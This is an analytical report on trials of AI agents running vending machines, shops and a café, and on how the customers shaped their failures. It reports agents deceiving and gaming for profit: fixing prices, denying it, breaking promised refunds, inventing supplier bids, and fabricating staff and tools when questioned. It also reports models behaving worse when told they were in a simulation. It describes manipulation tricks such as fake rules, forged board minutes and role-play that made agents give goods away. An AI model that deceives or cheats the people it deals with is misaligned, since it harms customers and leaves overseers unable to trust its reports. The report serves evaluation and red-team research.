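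Andon has tested that kind of competition in simulation with the Arena version of Vending-Bench, in which several agents run machines at the same location. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a later and more capable model than those in the first two phases, persuaded its competitors to fix prices and raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent them to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. The customers were simulated, so the results do not show how real office workers would respond to the higher prices.

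## Which failures needed these customers and which did not

An Anthropic employee was present at most of the shop's failures, but that is weak evidence that employees caused them, because hardly anyone else could have been there. A more useful test is whether a failure would have happened if every customer had been cooperative. A cooperative customer here is a good-faith customer who also tells the truth, accepts a refusal and doesn't want the agent to fail.

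A failure is *independent of customers* if it required nothing from them beyond buying and paying. It is *triggered by an ordinary request* if a cooperative customer could have caused it by asking for something or reporting a problem. It is *dependent on deliberate pressure* if somebody had to pressure the agent, lie to it or set a trap for it. Nobody can rerun the trial with other customers, so each classification below is a judgement.

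| Incident | Class | How sure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented payment account | Independent | Fairly sure | Customers only had to try to pay |
| Invented Andon employee, "Sarah" | Independent | Very sure | It concerned restocking, not a sale |
| Claim to be a person in a blue blazer | Independent | Fairly sure | It grew out of the "Sarah" dispute, though staff may have prolonged it |
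| Overnight talk of "eternal transcendence" | Independent | Very sure | Only the two agents took part |
| Coke Zero at $3.00 beside a free supply | Independent | Very sure | A customer tried to correct it |
| Tungsten cubes priced below cost | Ordinary request | Fairly sure | Claudius quoted without checking costs |
| $100 offer for Irn-Bru not taken up | Ordinary request | Fairly sure | A sincere offer would have looked the same |
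| Security job at $10 an hour | Ordinary request | Unsure | The report of theft may have been a prank |
| Discount codes and free goods | Deliberate pressure | Fairly sure | Staff argued for them, though some had a fair complaint |
| Unlawful onion contract | Deliberate pressure | Unsure | The engineer may have asked in earnest |
| Election of a human chief executive | Deliberate pressure | Very sure | It took a false claim about votes or a campaign |

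The number of incidents in each class means little, because Anthropic chose which stories to publish. The test also doesn't account for how much money each failure lost. A cooperative customer could have bought a cube below cost, but that mistake became the month's biggest loss only because of an office craze for the cubes.

Customers can also make a failure more likely without being necessary for it. Suppose an agent invents an important fact in 10% of weeks with staff customers and 8% of weeks with cooperative customers. Staff then account for a fifth of the cases in the weeks with staff customers, but nobody could tell which ones.

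Some incidents have to be split into parts before the test can be applied. In its August 2025 safety report, Andon Labs describes an office agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 that launched a "Happy Hour" and sold everything for $1, including special orders. One customer asked for a Tesla Cybertruck, and the agent agreed. Another bought a thousand $50 credits at $1 each, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill out of the $50,000 in credits. The agent estimated that it had promised goods costing about $493,345 for $40 in revenue. It cancelled orders after someone asked whether the offer was financially viable.

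Pricing everything at $1 for a sale was a business mistake that would have lost money with cooperative customers too, because they would have bought ordinary goods at that price. The failures involving the Cybertruck and the credits depended on customers who were trying to see how far the agent would go, so deliberate pressure accounts for nearly all of the half-million dollars.

### Failures without a troublesome customer

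The invented payment account is the simplest case. Claudius took payments through Venmo, a phone payment service, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. This would probably have hurt cooperative customers most, since they are the ones who follow payment instructions. Anthropic gives the error only one sentence and does not say how long it lasted or whether any money was misdirected. It has not published the messages either, so a confusing conversation with a tester could have prompted the error, but nothing suggests that one did.

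The identity episode began on the afternoon of 31 March 2025, when Claudius invented an Andon employee called Sarah and threatened to replace Andon after a real employee corrected it. The exchanges continued overnight, and Claudius claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon.

On the morning of 1 April, Claudius promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer. When staff objected, it became alarmed about its identity and tried to email Anthropic's security team.

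Claudius then realised that it was April Fool's Day. In its notes, it described a meeting that never took place, at which Anthropic security told it that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was human. It gave this explanation to baffled employees and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic doesn't know what set this off, but says Claudius had discovered some real deceptions in the setup, such as that it was talking to people on Slack, not by email. The experimenters, not the customers, had created those deceptions. The instructions also gave Claudius a name and a "home office", like a human owner, but stated plainly that it was a digital agent.

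The staff became involved late in the episode. They raised correct objections that any sensible customer might have made, but the emails to security came after those objections. Their questions may have prolonged the episode by giving Claudius something new to explain. They may also have helped end it by giving Claudius a reason to look for a way out, and the published account is consistent with both effects.

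No customers took part in the overnight exchanges. In phase two, Anthropic sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and Seymour Cash had been chatting all night. In one published exchange, Seymour announces "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and reports that the business has gone from $0 to $527 in 12 hours and 47 minutes. Seymour also claims an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents," though all the shops were in the United States and Britain. Claudius calls this "the absolute pinnacle of achievement" and adds that it has written 27 notes about the journey.

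Anthropic compares these conversations to a "spiritual bliss attractor state" described in the technical documentation for its Claude 4 models. A host of Latent Space recalled that when two Claudes talked to each other at length in Anthropic's tests, they drifted into emojis and remarks about silence being golden. Those tests had no shop or customers, so of the failures in the table, this one most clearly did not need employees as customers.

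Petersson thinks that hours of talking to each other brought out the agents' training, as their context filled with their own messages and little from outside. If he is right, customers may even have protected the agents, because a request for crisps would interrupt that build-up. On this account, the risk is highest when the office is empty. Anthropic eventually reduced the problem with firmer prompting.

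Customers can start a similar escalation with an ordinary request, such as asking for a refund. Andon's safety report describes a chief executive agent that waited more than 30 minutes for Andon's team to process refunds by hand while customers asked for their money. The agent filled its reasoning with phrases such as "EMPIRE NUCLEAR PAYMENT APOCALYPSE" and created many useless notes and tasks.

### Questions that made an invention grow

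Two other cases in that report show more clearly how questioning can extend a failure. Backlund asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it was using Amazon. It replied that an internal script put items in a shopping cart and stopped before payment. No such script existed. When he asked for more detail, it described the browser software and where the login details were stored. He then asked whether it was lying, and it said the script ran on a hidden server. When he asked for the tool's name, it gave one, along with a full list of inputs.

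Petersson asked another agent, running on the small model gpt-oss-20b, who made sure its prices were fair. It described a pricing team with four roles. When he asked for names, it fabricated four, even though its reasoning included a reminder not to fabricate real names.

The people asking were Andon's founders, not staff customers, and in each case the agent first made something up after a reasonable question. A cooperative customer might have left at that point. The founders kept asking, which made the record much longer and stranger, so the failure looks worse than the single false answer most customers would have received. But their questions also exposed the lie. If a customer had accepted the story about the pricing team, nobody would have recorded a failure.

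### The same business with simulated customers

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the simulation from which Project Vend grew, serves as a comparison because no company employees take part. Each agent started with $500 and a machine with 12 slots, and had to pay a $2 daily fee. The agent could email suppliers, search the web and keep notes, and it directed a second agent that stocked the machine and collected the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

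A formula simulated the customers. For each product, the language model GPT-4o supplied a normal price, a normal number of daily sales, and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. The program then adjusted sales for the price, weekday, month, weather and variety of stock, and added random noise. As an invented example using the simplest version of such a formula, suppose a drink sells 10 cans a day at $2.00 and has an elasticity of −1.5. Raising the price by 25%, to $2.50, cuts sales by 37.5%, to about six cans. If a rainy Monday lowers demand by another 20%, sales fall to five.

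The simulated customers could not speak to the agent, so they could not haggle or lie. If the agent emailed a wholesaler that existed in real life, GPT-4o wrote the wholesaler's reply, using information about the company from a web search.

Each model had five runs. Net worth at the end counted cash and unsold stock. These are some of the results from February 2025, for models that are now several generations old:

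| Operator | Average final net worth | Worst run | Average items sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| One human, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |

Most of the collapses started with a small misunderstanding about deliveries. An agent received an expected delivery date and assumed that the goods had arrived by that morning, though they might come later in the day. The stocking agent then reported that there was nothing to stock. A person would have waited or checked again, but the models often strayed from the task and never recovered.

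In the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent made this mistake and then decided to close the business. The simulation had no way to close it, so the $2 daily fee continued. The agent reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It later claimed that $24 had been stolen, which was 12 days of fees, and declared that the business no longer existed. When an automatic message kept telling it to continue its mission, its refusals grew stranger. The message may have affected the agent as persistent questions from staff could, although no person sent it.

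Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly believed that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It threatened legal action, shortening its notice from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. In the quarrel about Sarah, Claudius also threatened a business partner because of its own false belief, but more mildly.

In the simulation, which had no hagglers, GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human but earned less because it charged too little. This supports counting the sale of cubes below cost among the failures that did not need these customers, although the models in the simulation were different from Claudius's. A failure that recurs in the simulation doesn't need playful staff, but it could still be more frequent when they are around.

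A long history does not explain the collapses well either. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up, and across the models the day memory filled up was only weakly correlated (0.17) with the day sales stopped. Backlund later told Latent Space that very full contexts had crashed the models. The paper's measurements are better evidence than his recollection, but they cover only nine models.

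### Newer models in Vending-Bench 2 and Arena

Vending-Bench 2 extends the business to a simulated year and ranks models by their final bank balance, averaged over five runs. The benchmark also adds adversarial suppliers, failed or late deliveries, and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Backlund says models now survive the whole year "all the time," so the early type of collapse has largely disappeared.

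Balances have risen quickly. Inc. reports about $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, a record at the time. That is about 18% of the roughly $63,000 that Andon estimates a strong human strategy could make.

The competing agents in Arena share suppliers, see each other's stock, and can trade and send money. In a round on 24 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. The agents knew their rivals were AIs but not which models they were, because they went by human pseudonyms.

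As some models got better at business, they began to cheat the simulated parties. A customer asked Opus 4.6 for a $3.50 refund on a faulty product, which TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* identifies as an expired Snickers bar. The agent promised to pay but never did, reasoning that every dollar mattered. It avoided other refunds too. Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6* says the agent congratulated itself on saving hundreds of dollars through "refund avoidance."

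The trend since then is uneven. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model fixed prices less than its predecessors did, and that Andon found none of the deception seen in those earlier models. It also made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 returned to the earlier tactics and lied to a supplier about having a lower quote. Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which relies on a TechCrunch report.

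Cheating does not seem necessary for a good result. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.5 used clean tactics to beat Opus 4.7 in an Arena contest in April 2026. Altman was praising his own company's product, but Petersson also says that recent OpenAI and Google models almost never behave as the Claude models do. He adds that they might just be better at hiding it.

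### Would the office have noticed?

These findings point to a gap in the office trials. Staff looked for ways to make Claudius too generous and found many, but few tested whether it would keep money it owed them.

A missing $3.50 refund is easy to forget, though some of the staff would notice and could compare experiences in Slack. If an agent breaks three refund promises and each customer has a 20% chance of noticing and complaining, the chance that anyone complains is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Because Andon processed refunds by hand, a customer who did complain might reasonably blame a slow human. An employee who persuades the agent to give away a tungsten cube, however, knows at once and has a good story to tell.

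Customers also see only what the agent writes to them, so they can't tell a lie about a refund from a mistake. Petersson says the lying by Claude models in the simulation shows up mostly in their reasoning, where researchers can read the plan not to pay.

According to the August 2025 safety report, nearly all the deception Andon had found in its office shops involved agents inventing things to please customers. This may mean that the agents of that time weren't trying to cheat anyone. Opus 4.6 came later, and Petersson recalls that Andon had found nothing as worrying when it searched earlier models' simulation records. But some cheating in the shops may have gone unnoticed, and by 2026 they were running on newer models.

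### Simulated customers have a bias of their own

Anthropic says that simulations "only get you so far," and the simulation is not an unbiased check on the office results. Its designers choose whom the agent deals with, including how many suppliers are dishonest, and how often deliveries fail. In the original version, demand depended partly on GPT-4o's estimate of a normal price, and a formula like that would not have produced the request for a tungsten cube.

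Scoring agents on money alone, as Vending-Bench 2 does, creates another bias. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a newer vending benchmark, notes that it is hard to tell from final outcomes why an agent succeeded or failed. Petersson says instructions matter too. Models told that only their ethics counted stopped misbehaving, and those told to be aggressive became more aggressive.

Models may also behave differently when they believe that nobody is real. Backlund says they are extremely good at recognizing that they are in a simulation. When Andon told a model that it was in one and that its actions affected nobody, it behaved worse. The refund lies could therefore be a kind of play that would stop in a real shop. Petersson compares this to killing characters in a video game, which worries nobody because people know the difference between a game and real life. He wouldn't bet that models always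 know it.

Cheating probably also carried too little risk. When a host of Latent Space remarked that the simulation had no consequences for lying, neither founder disagreed. In a real office, the shop could lose a regular customer over an unpaid refund of $3.50. If that customer brings in a profit of $1 a week, losing them costs $52 over a year, so the lie loses money on average if it has more than about a 7% chance of driving them away. The same lie might be profitable at an airport, where few customers come back.

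## The same kind of agent with journalists, other offices and the public

Since late 2025, agents much like Claudius have also served people who do not build language models: journalists in two newsrooms, shoppers on a San Francisco street and café guests in Stockholm. These trials were not designed for comparison with Project Vend, and their models, goods and rules differed as well as their customers. They are still the best available evidence on how much the office shop's results depended on having Anthropic's staff as customers.

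### Three weeks at the Wall Street Journal

In mid-November 2025, as testing by its own staff slowed, Anthropic asked the Wall Street Journal to be the first outsider to try the agent. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, wrote the newspaper's account, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The shop was a cabinet with a large fridge bolted to its side and a touch screen for payment. It had no lock and no sensors to show Claudius what was inside. Stern unpacked the deliveries, loaded the shelves, logged the stock and fixed a makeshift security camera on top.

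The first version of the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model used in phase one. It followed its rules while only a few people could write to it on Slack. Then the newspaper opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists, who began to negotiate with it.

Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, tried to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. After several hours and more than 140 messages, Claudius went along with her and announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", intended to last a day. Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and must stop charging for goods. The rule was fake, but Claudius cut every price to zero.

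At about the same time, Claudius approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", the live fish and the wine, and gave them all away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red. The newspaper returned the PlayStation, which would have recovered a good part of that sum, but Stern gives no final figure. Claudius also seems to have failed at least once without being tricked. Stern found a colleague searching beside the machine for cash that Claudius said it had left there for her.

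After a week, the newsroom got a second version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius turned down requests for lower prices and special orders. Long then presented a forged document stating that the shop was a Delaware public-benefit corporation, a company with a legal purpose besides profit, and that its purpose included fun for the newspaper's employees. Fake minutes listed people from the Slack channel as board members and recorded that the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and temporarily halted all vending for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, and after the two agents discussed it, Seymour accepted the board's supposed actions and everything was free again.

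Anthropic and Andon suggested that Claudius might have broken down because its context window filled up and it lost track of its goals. This explanation fits Long's first success, which took hours, better than Barry's, which seems to have taken one demand. The orderly first days don't show whether the full context window was the cause, because opening the channel gave the agent much more text to handle and many more determined customers at the same time.

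Logan Graham of Anthropic added that the model in the trial had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic offers to users. That might explain why Claudius offered to buy stun guns and pepper spray for the journalists, although it had refused to order medieval weapons for Anthropic's staff. The lack of guardrails explains the coup less well, because a board resolution to give away snacks doesn't look harmful. A rule that only Andon could change the shop's purpose would probably have stopped the forged minutes from working, however long the chat history was.

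### The same models with different customers

The first newsroom version can be roughly compared with phase one because both used Claude Sonnet 3.7. If AI Central's figures are right, Anthropic's staff cost the shop about $200 over five weeks, or $40 a week. The journalists put it more than $1,000 in the red in about one week. Even if returning the PlayStation recovered half of that, the newsroom shop lost money more than ten times as fast. But Anthropic had offered the newspaper a newer version of the agent, so the tools and instructions may have differed even though the model was the same.

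The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* compares the newsroom's losses with Anthropic's own shop, which started making a profit after software updates and tighter controls. But the second newsroom agent had the newer model and a chief executive, as Anthropic's shop did in phase two, and the journalists still defeated it within two weeks. The model and the chief executive therefore cannot fully explain why one shop made money and the other gave its stock away. The difference in customers is the most likely explanation, although the newsroom agent may also have lacked some of the checks that protected Anthropic's shop.

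Anthropic's staff look fairly restrained by comparison. Forged documents claiming a board's authority are a more realistic threat to a business than most of the tricks they tried, because real fraudsters use such documents too.

But the journalists whom Anthropic invited to test an agent were unrepresentative of ordinary shoppers. They had permission to break it, their editors did not mind them spending hours on it, and a failure made a better article than a success. Graham called them the "most eloquent red teamers" he had ever seen. At 30 seconds each, Long's 140 messages would take 70 minutes. That is reasonable for a good story but a lot of work for a free bag of crisps, so an ordinary shopper would probably have given up much earlier. The formula for repeated attempts also does not fit Long's messages, because it assumes separate attempts and each message could build on the last.

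### Fortune's conference and other offices

Fortune held a shorter trial in 2026, before its June conference for chief operating officers in Scottsdale, Arizona. About 25 editors and reporters could ask an Andon agent called Vendo to get essential items for attendees. According to Lichtenberg, the journalists immediately tried to break it.

Vendo refused to supply edible insects, firearms or marijuana, though marijuana is legal in Arizona. One editor used Claude to write a fake letter on the hotel's letterhead. The letter included the names of senior Fortune staff and an instruction to treat the request as officially sanctioned. Vendo rejected this request too. It also refused to terminate itself and hand control back to a human.

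Agents may have become harder to fool with forged papers since the Journal's trial, but the forgeries were used to ask for different things. Petersson said he was relieved that it was not so easy to get illegal goods from an AI, and Claudius had also been better at refusing such requests than at protecting its margins. Vendo was also buying for a conference, not running a shop for profit, so it had no prices for anyone to talk down. Lichtenberg does not name the model or report what the trial cost.

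Ordinary orders caused more trouble than the tricks. With dozens of requests arriving at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them. It then rushed to order everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Petersson said that the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel. This could happen without any mischief, since twenty-five people making four ordinary requests each would produce a hundred.

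The staff who use Andon's machines at OpenAI and xAI work in the same profession as Anthropic's staff, but for different employers. If they test the agents as hard as Anthropic's staff did, the reason is more likely to be an interest in AI than loyalty or familiarity with Claude. The several attempts a day in Andon's safety report support this explanation, since they came from more than one company. A few weeks of sales in an insurance company's office, with no reporter present, would be much better evidence about ordinary customers.

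### A boutique on Union Street

Andon opened Andon Market, a boutique for the general public, on 10 April 2026 in Cow Hollow, a wealthy part of San Francisco. The shop's agent, Luna, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit. Luna found painters and contractors, chose the stock, and interviewed and hired shop assistants, whom Andon formally employs.

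Luna's early problems had little to do with customers. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employees' bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, and it kept ordering candles. Within two weeks of opening, it had muddled the work schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days. By then the business had lost $13,000.

The scheduling problems continued. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon told it to search its memory for its own rules. Petersson thought a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner. The lateness probably also reduced sales, because it sometimes left the shop closed for hours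 (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*).

Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to a Bloomberg report that appears in Accounting Today as *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. Observer reports that in May Luna put operating costs at roughly $14,300 a month and revenue at $6,000 to $8,000. Over 30 days, that is about $477 a day in costs and $200 to $267 in revenue, so the shop was taking in about half of what it needed.

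Most of this cost does not depend on how customers behave. Andon Market's home page lists opening hours totaling 56 a week. One assistant at $22 an hour would cost about $5,300 a month for those hours. Adding the rent brings the total to $12,800, or 90% of Luna's estimate. Claudius used space that Anthropic provided and had no shop assistants to pay. Luna would have had to give away 84 hoodies, priced at $75 each, for generosity alone to explain even the smaller monthly shortfall of $6,300.

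In April, Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders told KTVU that this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). After four months, the shop had made sales but no profit.

The experiment itself may have held sales down. The founders left out price tags so that customers would have to talk to Luna. To learn that a mug cost $28, a customer had to pick up a telephone receiver attached to an iPad, and some people will leave a shop rather than ask a price. Felix Johnson, who leads the store's human staff, told Axios (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026) that they weren't pushing sales and were just seeing what went right and wrong. The article wrongly calls Andon an arm of Anthropic, but Johnson's description of his own job is more reliable.

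The shop's visitors were not typical either. Axios met people who had made a special trip after hearing about the AI, and others who learned about it as they walked in. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) predicted that most of the revenue would come from tourists who wanted to film the telephone and buy a mug. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's site, acknowledges that curiosity about AI brought in some customers. The home page advertises the shop's appearance on the front page of the New York Times.

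These visitors' purchases partly resembled those of Anthropic's staff. Branded T-shirts had sold out by the time Bloomberg's reporter visited. Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* lists tungsten cubes among the stock, but doesn't say whether anyone bought them. The T-shirt sales suggest that some of the demand for Claudius's merchandise came from people who wanted a souvenir of an AI-run shop, and that people outside AI companies want one too.

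### A café in Stockholm

Andon Café opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. Human baristas make the coffee, and an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, does most of the managing. Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained food and outdoor seating permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. According to Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, the café made just over $5,700 in sales in roughly its first month and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs.

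The agent, Mona, bought some things the café could not use. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, and the baristas said the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports other orders, including 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins.

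Hanna Petersson of Andon blamed the context window. She said that once an old order drops out of it, Mona completely forgets having made the purchase. That could lead an agent to order napkins repeatedly, but it is a poor explanation for buying eggs in the first week without a stove to cook them on. These mistakes did not require anyone to trick Mona. The baristas turned them into an attraction by displaying the strangest purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

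Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that by November 2026 the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days, running the language model cost at least as much as the café took in. Sales in the first month had averaged about $200 a day. If a typical purchase was $8, that was about 25 purchases a day, so daily purchases would have fallen by more than half.

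Fading novelty may be part of the reason, although the season and the competition could also explain a good deal. If novelty did play a part, the café lost sales as it faded, because the people who found Mona amusing had been paying for their coffee. Claudius's shop probably did better once people got bored, since many of those who found Claudius amusing had cost it money.

### When the public plays tricks

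Some members of the public also try to trick these agents. Elliot Lee, a San Francisco resident, already knew about Andon Market when Axios watched him try to "gaslight" Luna into giving him a discount on a $75 hoodie and revealing its profit margins. Luna refused and deflected some of his questions to an "assistant". Lee said Luna had held up better than he expected.

PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that another customer offered to make a YouTube video about the shop in return for a discount and got a free sweatshirt. An NBC News reporter tried the same approach to get a candle, and Luna declined. Two cases are too few to show whether Luna was following a sensible rule, was more cautious with reporters, or just gave different answers on different days.

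The sweatshirt deal resembles the one with the supposed influencer at Anthropic, but it made more business sense because Andon Market depends on strangers who have seen it in the news or online. If the sweatshirt cost the shop $30 and other goods sell at a 40% margin, a video covers that cost once it brings in $75 of sales. An auditor who counted both deals only as free goods would miss this difference.

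An employee tested Luna too. The worker whom it later dismissed asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew its approval, but the worker bought the snacks anyway. People who deal with an agent every day have more chances than a tourist to learn what it will tolerate, whether or not they understand language models.

These few cases show that people outside AI companies also want to test agents, but not how common this is. Reporters were looking for interesting exchanges, so a customer who simply bought a candle would probably have been left out of the article. Luna also noticed that a reporter was in the shop during Lee's visit and put an enthusiastic note on its screen, so reporters may not have seen how it behaves when they aren't there.

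The shop also makes persistent testing harder than an office does. A visitor has to talk into a telephone in front of shop assistants and cannot see what worked for the previous customer. Neither obstacle existed on Slack. Anthropic's engineers would probably cause less trouble as customers on Union Street than in their own office.

### What else changed with the customers

The trials differ in so many ways that their results can't be ranked by type of customer. Andon Market and the café are still open, and the table shows figures from their first weeks or months.

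| Customers | Model | Duration | Main failures | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Five weeks | Discounts, cubes sold below cost | Down about $200 |
| Anthropic staff, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Several months | Onion contract, election of a chief executive | Few weeks with losses by the end |
| Up to 70 Journal reporters and editors, first version | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About one week | Invented rule, all prices at zero | Over $1,000 in the red before the PlayStation went back |
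| The same journalists, second version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About two weeks | Forged board papers, everything free | Bankrupt, amount not reported |
| About 25 Fortune editors and reporters | Not named | Run-up to a conference | Lost orders, late panic buying | Not reported |
| The public at Andon Market | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Since 10 April 2026 | Over-ordering, scheduling | Costs of $14,300 a month, revenue of $6,000 to $8,000 |
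| The public at Andon Café | Google Gemini | Since mid-April 2026 | Over-ordering, few customers | $5,700 in sales, over $16,000 spent in the first month |

Judged by profit alone, Anthropic's staff in phase two were the best customers any of these agents had. Staff customers could harm a shop's accounts, but they were also a captive market for scarce merchandise, and Claudius had no rent or baristas to pay for. An agent that earned $200 a week could look successful in a lunchroom but hopeless in a shop on Union Street. Comparing losses from undeserved concessions would be fairer than comparing profits, because it would leave out rent, but nobody has published those losses for any of the public businesses.

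The main difference in the failures is that large giveaways happened in offices, while the public businesses mostly bought too much and sold too little. The customers may be the reason, but Luna's newer model may also be harder to persuade, and human assistants and baristas stand between customers and the goods. A barista told that a fictitious board had made all the coffee free might check with Andon before serving it. Testing how much the model mattered would require putting Luna's model in the newsroom, or Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the boutique.

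Problems with memory are easier to compare, since they appeared with every kind of customer. Claudius returned to discounts it had decided to end, Vendo lost orders, Luna forgot its attendance policy and Mona forgot what it had bought. The agents used models from at least two companies, and their mistakes probably don't share a single technical cause, because forgetting a policy stored in a file is different from running out of room in the context window. Many of the mistakes happened without anyone trying to cause them, so a business that replaced Anthropic's engineers with well-behaved customers would still have to deal with them.

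## Ways to measure and reduce the effect of staff customers

A company could learn more about how staff customers affect its office trial by changing how it runs and records the trial than by comparing it with shops elsewhere. Several of these changes are inexpensive, though some only measure the distortion without reducing it.

### Labelling each request

A dated log of requests and answers is much more useful if it also includes a code for each customer and a label for the customer's intent. With the codes, researchers can see when 30 requests came from one person without learning who it was. They can use the labels to work out the mix of customers and the average result for each type. Keeping these records doesn't change how customers behave, so pranksters could still bankrupt the shop.

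Judging intent from a few lines of chat is hard, and people will disagree. The usual precaution is to have two raters label the same requests separately, then correct their rate of agreement for chance. Cohen's kappa does this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of requests on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each rater used every label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agreed.

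Suppose that two raters label 200 requests. They agree that 170 are good-faith and 14 are adversarial. They disagree on the other 16, and each rater calls 8 of those adversarial. They therefore agree on 92% of requests. But each called 11% of requests adversarial, so they would agree on about 80% by chance (0.89² + 0.11²), and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.59. The adversarial share is 7% if both raters have to agree and 15% if one is enough. The invented shop that broke even when testers sent about 8% of requests would make a profit at 7% and a loss at 15%.

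The raters who label customers as adversarial should not see how the agent responded. If they do, they may label everyone who got a free cube as adversarial, and the agent will then appear to handle adversarial customers badly by definition. Asking customers what they were trying to do would also help, although someone who was playing a joke may claim to have been testing security.

A language model can do much of the labelling. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label the messages in 1,000 real chatbot conversations, and checked the method against human labels on a smaller set. A message could have more than one label, which suits customers with mixed motives. Their categories cover aims such as finding information or editing text, so a shop would need to add categories for haggling and deception.

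If two people each label the same 1,000 requests at a minute per request, the work takes about 33 hours in total. If a model labels them all and the two people check 200, the human work falls to under seven hours. The labeling model should probably come from a different developer than the shopkeeper, since a Claude model that treats a forged document as real when running the shop might make the same mistake when labeling.

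### Separating testing from trade

A company that labels requests can report good-faith and adversarial business separately. Anthropic described this distinction in December 2025 but didn't give separate figures. Such figures would stop a burst of pranks from hiding an improvement in ordinary trade. They take little extra work once the labels exist, but they can't remove interference between testers and honest customers.

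Running the tests at set times, with named testers, deals with more of the problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides its own evaluations in a similar way. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications for three kinds of testing. Model testing checks whether an application can do what its developer claims. In red teaming, NIST asks testers to make the application break set rules. Field testing covers regular use, and according to NIST it can show how often an interaction helps or harms people, and whom it affects. The pilot's final report, NIST (2025), combines expert ratings of the conversations with the testers' own impressions.

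An office shop could have a few named employees attack a copy of the agent for one week in five. The copy would have its own notes, budget and Slack channel, so nothing the testers won could affect other customers. Each tester would write down the aim of an attempt before making it, which is more reliable than having a rater guess the aim. In the other four weeks, everyone would agree to use the shop only for things they wanted.

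Some employees would break the agreement, and others might be more polite to the vending machine than they normally would be because the company had asked them to. A schedule also loses some of the tricks that bored employees would invent on their own. They might never have rigged an election, for example, if it had been an assigned task. Because the company decides how many attempts to make, it can use the testing weeks to measure how often tricks succeed, but not how often customers would try them.

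### Customers from outside the company

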